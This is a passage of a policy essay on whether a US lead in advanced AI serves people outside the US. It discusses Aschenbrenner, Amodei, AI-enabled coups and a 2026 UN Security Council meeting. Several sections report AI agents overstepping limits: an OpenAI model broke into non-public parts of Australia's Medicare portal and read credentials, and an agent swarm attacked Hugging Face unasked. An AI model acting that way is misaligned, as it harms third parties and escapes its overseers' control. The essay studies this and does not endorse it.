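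His plan is for the United States and its allies to protect their laboratories from spies, keep a lead of perhaps two years, and use some of that time to make AI safe. He calls an early safety treaty with China "fanciful", because either side could gain too much by cheating. The Americans and Soviets could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each still had thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly building a few more. With AI, a few months of secret work might be decisive. Once the United States is clearly going to win, he would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs if it accepted rules on safety and on the spread of AI.

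Aschenbrenner wants to stop the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) from making its rule permanent, but after winning he would promise to leave it alone. Though generous for a victor, that offer fits badly with his reasons for wanting to win, because the people most exposed to the danger he describes would keep the same government. Countries in neither camp appear in the plan almost only as part of "the rest of the world", on which the United States would enforce safety norms.

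### Amodei's coalition, from 2024 to 2026

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed something similar in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but with a coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", in the lead. Its members would secure their chip supply, scale up AI quickly and delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use AI to gain military superiority and share its benefits with a growing group of countries that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Eventually, even the coalition's worst adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete.

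By January 2026, Amodei was more worried about the coalition's own members. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize or entrench power, putting democracies that are strong in AI second, behind the CCP. He compared them to an immune system, which the body needs but which can attack it. His rule is that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

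Amodei completely rules out two uses of AI, mass propaganda and *domestic* mass surveillance. His limit on surveillance, like the one Anthropic defended against the Pentagon, leaves a government free to spy on people abroad. But he also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses, under which large-scale AI surveillance could sometimes count as a crime against humanity. This taboo would protect people in Nairobi too, if the democracies applied it to themselves.

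In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Under his proposal, companies would host permanent outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to how fast they advance, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought the companies could do this without giving up the American lead. He also wanted measures to preserve that lead, including limits on China's access to advanced chips and better protection against model theft, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November 2026, he rejected a complete pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

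In 2024 he wanted the coalition to scale quickly, and two years later he wanted it to slow down as far as its lead allowed. The later plan is better because it uses the lead for something other than winning. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and supplies the US military, so its chief executive has a commercial interest in the policy. Outsiders therefore have reason to look for independent support for it, though his interest doesn't make him wrong.

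His company, Anthropic, makes the same case in *2028 AI leadership*, which holds that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. In Senate testimony, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Chhabra (2025), described the choice as one between democratic and authoritarian values.

### Dominance and stewardship

The US government describes its aims differently. In *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the Trump administration described "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It promised that winning would bring a golden age "for the American people", and quoted the president's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

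Other countries do get something from the plan. The administration wants to export American chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", partly so that they don't buy from China. It also expects allies to copy American export controls. If allies sell what the United States withholds, the administration proposes to use secondary tariffs and the foreign direct product rule, which can apply American law to a chip factory in Taiwan.

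A government seeking dominance and one acting as a steward would often do the same things. Either would protect models from thieves and might give a friendly country's hospitals cheap access. They would act differently when helping others would shrink their lead. Suppose an American laboratory finds a training method that makes models much less likely to deceive their users and also somewhat better at everything else. A steward would want Chinese laboratories to have it, because a deceptive Chinese model could hurt anyone. A government seeking dominance would want to keep it secret, because its dominance grows when others fall behind, even if they are the people a steward is supposed to look after.

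A defender can say that dominance is a means to stewardship, which is roughly how Amodei treats it. But then the leading country should be able to say how large a lead is enough and what it will do once it has one. Aschenbrenner gives a partial answer, a two-year lead followed by a deal. The phrase "unquestioned and unchallenged" doesn't suggest any point at which the United States' lead would be large enough. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Trump summed up his view in September as "whoever wins AI wins".

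### The argument in steps

Without the rhetoric, the argument goes like this:

1. Somebody will control advanced AI.
2. In practice it will be either a democracy or an autocracy, which for now means the United States or China.
3. The democracy would treat outsiders better.
4. So the democracy should lead.

The conclusion also depends on what must be sacrificed to get the lead, since a slightly better holder doesn't justify every sacrifice. But the three premises need checking first.

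### Whether anybody will control it

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, a reply to Amodei's 2024 essay, that the entente strategy would harm American security as well as everyone else's. He reasons that nobody yet knows how to control AI much more capable than people, so a race to build it could end with the AI in control, whichever country got there first.

Amodei now cites similar dangers as a reason to slow down. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) sees a contradiction here. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks why we should assume that the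 United States would still control AI if it became so powerful that factories, energy supplies and alliances no longer mattered.

The lesser-evil argument depends on AI being powerful enough to dominate the world but still obedient to whoever built it. Amodei could answer that slowing down is meant to keep AI obedient. His plan might work, but the government leading the race is less likely to adopt it because Trump opposes slowing down.

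The premise could also fail in a less frightening way, if many countries end up with strong AI and none has a decisive advantage. *China won't win the AI race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the idea of such an advantage "tremendously underexamined". Bauschard similarly asks how a somewhat better model would let a country dominate others militarily. If it wouldn't, outsiders would face something like today's balance of power and would have no need to hope that any country wins.

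Amodei replies that each generation of AI can help build the next, so a small lead may grow until nobody can catch up. He adds that even a stable balance of power could leave billions of people inside autocratic blocs whose governments had become almost impossible to overthrow. A government has some reason to guard against a lead growing like that, but how far it should go depends on how likely that is, and there is very little evidence about it.

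### Whether the choice is between Washington and Beijing

The failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946 gives some support to Aschenbrenner's doubts about treaties. But his plan ends with China accepting common rules, so he must think such rules can hold when one side is far enough ahead. They might also hold earlier if inspectors could detect a secret training run within weeks, before it changed the balance of power. Whether inspectors could do that is partly a technical question, which can't be settled by calling the idea fanciful.

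Describing the choice this way can also help bring it about. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's warnings make the dangerous world he describes more likely. A government that sees AI as a matter of national survival will turn to military force and deterrence, its rivals will do the same, and the threat to humanity as a whole gets less attention.

Reactions to Amodei's September essay show how this might happen. The Polish TVN24 report *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"* describes him as saying that a Chinese lead would gravely threaten the United States and the world. China's state newspaper Global Times called the essay a veiled appeal to contain China. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that spreading fear and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*,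 Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, thought Amodei might be right about the threat but unwise to put it first. He would start from what both countries stand to lose.

China's government would probably have objected to export controls however politely Amodei described them. And hostile language didn't end all cooperation. Later that month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is far from joint control, but it shows that the two governments can make agreements about AI before either has won.

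Several states could also share control, with or without China. The lesser-evil argument rules this out only by assuming that one country will lead. That assumption may be correct, but someone who wants the United States to lead can't use it as a reason to stop looking for alternatives.

### How democracies treat people who can't vote for them

The lesser-evil argument depends on how governments treat people who are not their citizens. Its premise about outsiders seems obvious because most people would much rather live in the United States or Germany than under the CCP, but that preference concerns how governments treat their own citizens.

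William McKinley, an elected president, made a lesser-evil argument about the Philippines. According to a visitor's later account, he said in 1899 that he couldn't hand the islands to France or Germany, and that the Filipinos were unfit to govern themselves. Filipinos had by then proclaimed a republic, but the options he listed did not include recognizing it. As many as 200,000 Filipino civilians died of violence, famine and disease in the war that followed, and the Philippines did not become independent until 1946.

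Elections protect people, but mostly those who can vote in them. The economist Amartya Sen observed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning multiparty democracy. A government that has to face voters and a free press has a strong reason to act in time. Up to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under a government in London that answered to voters in Britain and not to anyone in Bengal. India has not had a famine on that scale since independence.

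In war, elections can even make things worse for foreigners. The political scientist Alexander Downes studied wars since 1816 in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006) and found that democracies were, if anything, somewhat more likely than other states to target enemy civilians, mostly in long wars of attrition when leaders were desperate to win or to save their own soldiers' lives. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke counts 64 covert attempts by the United States to change foreign governments during the Cold War. The United States helped overthrow elected leaders in Iran and Guatemala.

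American surveillance law explicitly treats voters and outsiders differently. In 2008 Congress let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant, but forbade them to target Americans under the same power.

Defenders argue persuasively that a democracy with this much power should be compared with an autocracy that has similar power. Germany after 1945 comes close to an experiment in that comparison, because the victors had almost complete control over a defeated people who couldn't vote them out. In the west, the Americans, British and French oversaw the creation of a democracy that soon governed itself. In the east, the Soviet Union installed a dictatorship, and its troops put down an uprising in 1953. Germans had no vote in either country, but they were better off in the American zone than in the Soviet one.

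They can also point to institutions that have sometimes worked for foreigners:

- **Courts:** in 2008 the US Supreme Court held that foreigners imprisoned at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention.
- **The press:** American journalists exposed the torture of Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib in 2004, and several of the soldiers responsible went to prison.
- **Elections:** later in 2008 Americans elected Barack Obama, who had promised to close Guantánamo.

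China has no independent courts or newspapers to help foreigners its government abuses, as the United States does. But Guantánamo was still open when Obama left office, largely because Congress, whose members had to consider their voters, refused to pay for moving prisoners to the United States. Foreign aid has been similarly unreliable. Amodei lists PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV, among the efforts that have saved tens of millions of lives. In January 2025 President Trump froze most foreign aid within hours of taking office, which interrupted HIV treatment in several countries for patients who had no vote in American elections.

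Some critics of the argument doubt that China would treat foreigners any worse. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the American magazine Current Affairs, argues that authoritarianism describes how a country is run internally, not whether it threatens others. It accuses Amodei of handing AI to the world's most lethal military. China, by contrast, last fought a major war in 1979.

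That comparison is fair, but it is weak evidence of what China would do with overwhelming power. China's treatment of people already under its full control is better evidence, and Aschenbrenner mentions a million Uyghurs in camps and the end of Hong Kong's freedoms. Authoritarian rule can also reach people abroad, and he adds that Chinese police have taken in families whose children attended protests overseas.

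*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the most hopeful case for China. A government that could stop any violent rebellion with tiny drones might have less need to police what people say and think, so the CCP might then allow more personal freedom than it does now. But the post points out that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed control even when firmly entrenched, and that free speech matters less if it can't change anything. Someone in Kenya who relied on the CCP becoming more tolerant would therefore be taking a large risk.

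On the whole, the premise is probably true of the United States and China. But the difference between them is much smaller for an outsider than for a citizen, and an outsider can rely on it only as long as American courts, newspapers and elections keep working.

### Whether the winner would still be a democracy

Aschenbrenner's robot police would be as obedient to a president as to a general secretary. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup has always needed many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside, and their refusal is one of a democracy's last protections. AI could remove it in three ways:

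- A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- Someone who builds AI systems could give them secret loyalties, which later systems might inherit and which nobody notices before a coup.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Davidson and his colleagues recommend that governments buy AI from several suppliers, give more than one branch of government access to the strongest systems, and require those systems to obey the law instead of any one person. A government in a hurry would find each of these inconvenient, because a single project that answers to one office is faster and easier to keep secret.

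Amodei similarly fears that too few people will have their "fingers on the button". In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher proposes a useful test for any safeguard, which is to assume that Americans will one day elect a would-be tyrant and to design a government that would survive him.

The argument also depends on how democratic the leading country is now. In its 2026 report, V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, classed the United States as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one, for the first time in more than fifty years. An electoral democracy holds real multiparty elections but has weaker checks on the executive. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, still rated the country Free, though its score had fallen from 94 out of 100 in 2010 to the low eighties. These ratings depend partly on experts' judgement, and an election could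 reverse the trend.

China's Freedom House score is below 10, so the ratings still support a preference for the United States. The ratings are a bigger problem for Aschenbrenner's best point, that democracies correct their mistakes. A president who used advanced AI to avoid ever losing an election would remove the means of correcting that mistake. A two-year lead could fit within one four-year presidential term, so a president might have enough time to do this.

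### A gamble with invented numbers

Nobody knows how a race would turn out, so anyone making the lesser-evil argument has to compare options with uncertain outcomes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that democratic control is worth 0.8, autocratic control 0.2 and a catastrophe 0.

If the democracies proceed carefully, they have a 0.5 chance of leading. With a value of 0.8 if they lead and 0.2 if they don't, the expected value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. If they race, their chance of leading rises to 0.7, and the expected value rises to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

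Racing also adds some risk of catastrophe, because companies cut short their tests and rivals have more reason to attack each other's data centres. If *r* is that added risk, racing is worth (1 − *r*) × 0.62. This is more than 0.50 only if *r* is less than 1 − 0.50/0.62, or about 19 percent, so someone who accepts these numbers should favour racing only if they think the added risk is below that.

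The answer changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Value without racing | Value of racing, before added risk | Racing pays only if it adds less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.50 | 0.62 | 19% |
| Democratic control is worth only 0.3 to someone in Kenya | 0.25 | 0.27 | 7% |
| Racing creates a 20% chance that a winning democracy's own leaders seize power, which is worth 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 7% |
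| The alternative is joint control, worth 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.62 | No risk is low enough |

The Kenyan's row shows the problem with letting one electorate decide. If racing adds a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, an American who values democratic control at 0.8 can reasonably vote to race. A Kenyan who values it at 0.3 can reasonably object, but has no vote despite facing the same risk.

Joint control beats racing even though it is worth less than democratic control, because a race might end with the autocracy in front. This assumes that joint control is attainable. Suppose instead that trying for it succeeds with probability *p*, and that failure leaves the democracies where careful progress would have left them, at 0.50. Trying is then worth 0.50 + 0.2*p*. That is better than racing when *p* is above 60 percent if racing adds no risk, or above 29 percent if racing adds a 10 percent risk. Trying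 would be less attractive if failure let China get ahead, which is why Amodei wants to keep export controls while negotiating.

Aschenbrenner would dispute the sign of *r*. He thinks a tight race is the most dangerous situation, and that a comfortable lead lets the leader pause for six months partway through to make its systems safe. If he is right, getting further ahead could lower the risk of catastrophe, and there would be no trade-off.

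This is the best objection to the calculation, but how strong it is depends on how the leader gets ahead. A leader that guards its secrets gains time without building anything faster, while one that skips tests takes on the risk at once and gets the time later, if at all. The objection also holds only if the leader is willing to stop. In September 2026 the United States was ahead and the head of one of its main AI companies was asking for time, but the president refused to slow down because China might catch up.

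### Preferring a holder and owing it obedience

Suppose the danger of Chinese control is real and near, no joint arrangement is attainable, and the United States can take the lead without adding much risk. People everywhere then have a reason to prefer an American lead. The United States may also be permitted to take it, even if doing so does some harm to others who never agreed.

Two American cases about docks show how far such a permission goes. In 1904 Sylvester Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a storm came up, and he tied his boat to Henry Putnam's dock. Putnam's servant untied it, and the storm wrecked the boat and injured the family. Vermont's highest court held that Ploof could sue, because the emergency had entitled him to use the dock. In 1910 Minnesota's highest court held that a steamship's owner had to pay for damage to a dock in Duluth,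 even though the crew had done nothing wrong by keeping the ship tied there during a storm.

If the lesser-evil argument is sound, the United States is in a position like that of Ploof, who tied his boat to Putnam's dock in a storm. Others may have a duty not to wreck its project while the danger lasts, as Putnam had a duty not to untie the boat. The United States would owe compensation for the harm it did, even if it was right to go ahead. But Ploof had no right to tell other boats where to tie up, or to stay after the weather cleared. Similarly, the argument wouldn't give the United States authority over others, or a right to keep control after the danger passed.

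Defenders might say that the emergency requires outsiders to do more than stand aside, because those who ignore American rules make a Chinese victory more likely. A company that smuggles advanced chips to a Chinese military laboratory does help to bring about the greater evil, and it has a duty to stop. But that duty comes from the harm, as does the duty not to help build a biological weapon, so it doesn't cover conduct that brings China no closer to control. A university in Nairobi that trained its own model and kept it secure would have no duty to stop when Washington told it to, even if it hoped that the United States would stay ahead.

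## The Security Council meeting of September 2026: objections from those without a vote

People outside the United States have no vote on its AI policy, but their governments can object to it in public. Several did so at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, invited three AI company heads and a leading scientist to speak. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

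### Who should make the rules

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that he wanted them shaped by "governments accountable to the people they serve". He did not specify which governments in that statement. A law passed by the US Congress would fit his description, even though Australians would have had no say in it. But he also said that no country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

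Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and common testing standards. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, named three threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI.

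The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the companies were right that preventing disaster couldn't be left to them. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he wants the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, to look for a single set of global safety standards. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the situation to the dawn of the atomic age and wanted states to write rules together within the UN. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned that hesitating now could lead to catastrophe.

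China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported closer international cooperation but put more weight on each country's freedom to choose its own AI technology. He warned against unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony". According to a Chinese-language report by 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Russia's deputy ambassador said states should decide on controls at the national level, which put him closer to the United States than to France on that point.

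Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". He said the American people's representatives would legislate for Americans, and told the other governments, "You should do the same for your people." These remarks, quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, are the clearest statement so far of whom the US government thinks it acts for.

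### Equal sovereigns

Kratsios's position rests on a respectable principle. The UN Charter treats states as sovereign equals, and a government that answers to its own people has an authority over them that no foreign official has. Kenyans can vote out a Kenyan government that regulates AI badly, but they could influence a world regulator only through a long chain of delegates, many of them appointed by unelected governments. National rules also limit the damage from mistakes, because a country that bans something useful can see how its neighbours fared without the ban.

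This principle also protects weak states, since it gives a large country no right to make rules for a small one. For that reason, it can't support a claim to control AI on behalf of humanity. If Congress legislates only for Americans, it isn't a trustee for anyone else.

The US government hasn't kept to the principle. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. Retaliating against real discrimination is ordinary trade policy, but parliaments had adopted many of those rules for their own people. And less than two months after Kratsios spoke, the Commerce Department issued its rule on whom foreign data centres may serve, although on his principle Malaysians should decide that for data centres in Malaysia.

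Suppose, though, that the United States did keep to it. Australia's experience suggests what an outsider could then expect.

### The Medicare intrusion

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an unreleased model in an internal training and evaluation environment to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in Victoria, Australia. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that the model ran commands there, read internal files and credentials, and saved its own files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened any patient's records.

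The intrusion happened on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it while reviewing its training runs after the attack on Hugging Face, and told the Australian government in September, twelve weeks after the intrusion. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed it in New York on the day of the Security Council meeting. A parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned the company on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

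According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

Australia can do several things about this by legislating for its own people. It is reviewing its websites and can secure them better. It can prosecute or sue if the company broke Australian law, though it would need American help to make anyone in San Francisco attend court. The government is considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Because OpenAI wants Australian customers, Australia could also make safe testing a condition of selling there, much as the European Union does with its AI Act.

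None of this would let an Australian inspector into the training environment where the agent went wrong. OpenAI has since started to monitor training models in real time, and it warned New South Wales of a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This was the most useful change anyone made, and OpenAI made it by choice. Conditions on market access also influence only companies that want to sell in Australia. A laboratory with no Australian customers could run the same test with the same result, because its agent could still reach Australian websites.

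A defender of the American position can fairly say that the system coped, since nobody found stolen patient data, the company apologized, and Australia's parliament asked its questions. American voters didn't fare much better. Görgen notes that OpenAI's agents also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that outside researchers discovered this before the company did. But Congress could still pass a law on how OpenAI tests its agents, while Australia's parliament can't easily enforce one in California. Australia is also a rich American ally. OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organizations worldwide about such incidents, and most of them could not expect its chief strategy officer to fly in and apologize.

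Sovereign equality itself gives Australia a stronger claim than Kratsios allowed. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail in Canada damaged farms across the border in Washington State. The United States complained, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. It ordered limits on the smelter's emissions as well as compensation. Canada could regulate its own smelters, but it couldn't dismiss the American farmers' complaints by saying that the United States was free to do the same. The Medicare intrusion may have been too minor to count as serious injury. A worse one might count, and a government that legislated only for its own people would then be failing in a duty it owes other states as equals.

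### No vote

Some people who object to being left out want a part in the decision, while others would be satisfied with compensation or the ability to switch to another supplier.

Steven Boykey Sidley, a professor of practice at the University of Johannesburg, wants a say in the decision. In Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, he asks when the rest of humanity consented to AI, and quotes the American campaigner Tristan Harris's complaint that about six people are deciding the future for eight billion. Sidley proposes to "put it to the vote", but admits he has no idea what the question on the ballot would be.

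Görgen, a Brazilian policy specialist, objects that governments of the Global South are absent from the meetings that decide who will have authority over AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which would also decide how companies report incidents. China's premier, Li Qiang, warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, though China is one of those countries.

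In 2024, a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

This objection is strongest as a demand for a seat on the bodies where governments make rules. The all-affected principle might support a worldwide ballot, but Sidley's trouble with the question shows why a seat would be more useful. A Kenyan official on a standards committee could argue for testing models in Swahili, a request that voters couldn't make through a yes-or-no vote on AI.

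### No remedy

Someone who had no say in a decision can still ask a court to remedy the harm it did. When the Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI for using its articles to train models, OpenAI told the Delhi High Court in January 2025 that Indian courts had no jurisdiction because the company had no office in India and kept its training data on servers elsewhere. Meta used the same defence when content moderators in Kenya sued after losing their jobs, but the Kenyan Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that they could sue the company there.

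Brazil has gone furthest. In August 2024 a supreme court judge blocked the social network X, which had closed its Brazilian office and refused to name a legal representative. X gave in and paid its fines, and service returned in October. The following July, Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods. One of the reasons he gave was that Brazilian courts had issued unlawful orders to American social media companies.

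So a country with a big market and a determined court can provide a remedy at home, at least if it can withstand the retaliation. Smaller countries would have to rely on American law. Of the objections, this is probably the one the United States could answer most easily. Congress could require American companies to tell foreign victims promptly when an AI agent breaks into their systems, and let those victims sue in American courts on the same terms as Americans. Neither measure would require a global regulator, so Kratsios could accept both.

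### No exit

Customers have less need for a vote if they can switch to another provider. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Council that the company had relied on a Chinese model to help defend itself because comparable American tools were more restricted (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports his account). Safeguards against hackers can also block defenders, who may need to ask a model for the same things.

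This example supports Fu Cong's case for open models, and China's commercial interest in them doesn't make the case wrong. Once a company has downloaded an open model's weights, no official in Washington or Beijing can switch the model off by letter. Hugging Face was also safer because a second country had built a good model, which is a problem for people who want the United States to win a decisive lead for everyone's sake.

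Other countries have looked for the same kind of exit, but most of them have swapped one dependence for another:

- **Singapore** built its language model for Southeast Asia on models from Google and Meta, and then in late 2025 released a version based on one from Alibaba, a Chinese company.
- **Chile** led the development of Latam-GPT, which researchers from across Latin America launched in February 2026 so that the region would have a model of its own. They built it on Meta's open Llama model.
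- **South Africa** is the first site for the data centres that Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, is building for African users. Their chips come from Nvidia, so American export rules cover them.

Open weights give these countries real independence in using a model, but they still rely on someone else to make the next one.

Being able to find alternatives to American models also protects countries only as customers. It doesn't protect them from the effects of a model that escapes its developer's control. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, could have bought all its AI from China, or bought none, and OpenAI's agent would still have been able to break into its portal.

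### Unequal benefit

At the Council's debate on AI in September 2025, Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism". Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had said that July that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the Global South had the least computing power, talent, data and money. Delangue told the 2026 meeting that powerful AI worried him less than its unequal distribution, including between powerful states and the rest, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*.

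Kratsios replied that the United States wanted its "allies and partners" to share in the technology's benefits, and that bodies like the Council should help countries build their own capacity. This addresses the objection about unequal benefits better than it addresses the others, because a government can share benefits without sharing power. A government that keeps the power can also withdraw the benefits, as the United States did with Fable 5 in June.

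Unequal benefit also makes Kratsios's advice harder to follow. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, told the 2025 debate that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had the regulations they needed, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. A country with no AI law, no testing laboratory and few engineers can be fully sovereign and still unable to do much for its people. Its own government is partly responsible for that, and Attaf did speak of weak African institutions. But equal sovereignty still protects a country like Somalia far less than it protects the United States.

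### Whom people trust

Diplomats may not speak for the public, so it helps to have asked people directly. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, India, Indonesia, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, about whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, the figures were:

| Regulator | Share who trust it to regulate AI effectively |
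|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% |
| The European Union | 53% |
| The United States | 37% |
| China | 27% |

These answers give Kratsios some support, because people trusted their own governments more than either AI superpower. They give less support to the idea that the world would gladly leave AI to the United States. Even Americans were divided, with 44 percent trusting their own country to regulate it. The answers support the lesser-evil argument a little more, since the United States scored ten points higher than China, but the regulator with no leading AI company scored higher than both.

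Trust isn't the same as authorization, since a patient may trust a surgeon completely and still refuse the operation. Pew also asked about effectiveness, not about a right to decide, and opinion may have changed since the incidents of 2026. A newer Australian poll by JWS Research found that 44 percent saw AI as a risk and 17 percent as an opportunity. It was run in August 2026, before the Medicare intrusion became public. The result may explain why Australian politicians took the intrusion so seriously, but it doesn't show whom Australians would want in charge.

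### The UN panel and the talks between two countries

Every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so its votes on AI are the closest thing to a count of where outsiders' governments stand. In August 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution, without a recorded vote, that created two bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess AI's risks and opportunities but may not prescribe policy. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others. A UN briefing transcript dates the Dialogue's first session to 6 and 7 July 2026, in Geneva.

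The United States let the resolution through, but voted against the panel's members in the Assembly in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The US delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

That is an overwhelming defeat, but 72 members didn't vote, and the 117 in favour had approved a list of experts who have no power over anyone. The vote shows that most governments want a common source of advice about AI. It doesn't show how many would accept common rules, and some of those in favour would surely refuse inspectors.

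In September the panel published an account of the attack on Hugging Face, so ministers in countries without AI laboratories, such as Liberia, could read about it without depending on OpenAI's version. In November, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that developing countries still had little influence over technologies that will shape their economies, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*.

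Meanwhile, the two countries with the most influence held their own talks. Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the day after the Council met. Before the visit, The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond* reported that their governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. They then agreed on a channel for incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI.

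Other countries gain from the US-China channel if it prevents a war or a disaster, and two governments can agree faster than 193. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the 1963 nuclear test ban in under two weeks, then opened it to all countries, and over 100 had signed by the end of the year. Most of those countries had no part in writing the treaty, but they could choose whether to join it, whereas so far other countries can't join the US-China channel. The channel would also have been no use to Australia in June, because the system was American and the victim was neither American nor Chinese.

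### State consent in place of votes

If outsiders can't vote in American elections and a world election isn't feasible, their governments might agree to rules on their behalf. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a version of this idea in "Democratic Legitimacy and International Institutions" (2010). He doubts that global democracy would treat people as equals, partly because they have such different stakes in international decisions. He prefers a voluntary association of states, provided that the states represent their people and can bargain on fair terms.

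Kratsios's principle leaves out treaties, which equal sovereigns can make without creating a world government. A treaty that Kenya had negotiated and ratified could impose duties on it that no American rule can.

Fair terms would be hard to get. If Washington offered Kenya frontier models in return for obeying American rules on who may build AI, Kenya might accept because it would otherwise go without. Its signature would then be little better evidence of free consent than the Bank of Korea's was in 2008. Kenya would get better terms by negotiating as part of a bloc, which is one use for the G20 and the African Union.

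The other condition excludes far more people. V-Dem estimates that about three quarters of humanity live under autocratic governments. That includes India, whose government rejects the label, but the share would be over half even without India. If only representative governments can consent, most people have nobody to consent for them. But if any government can consent, a dictator could give up his subjects' interests and keep whatever he got in exchange.

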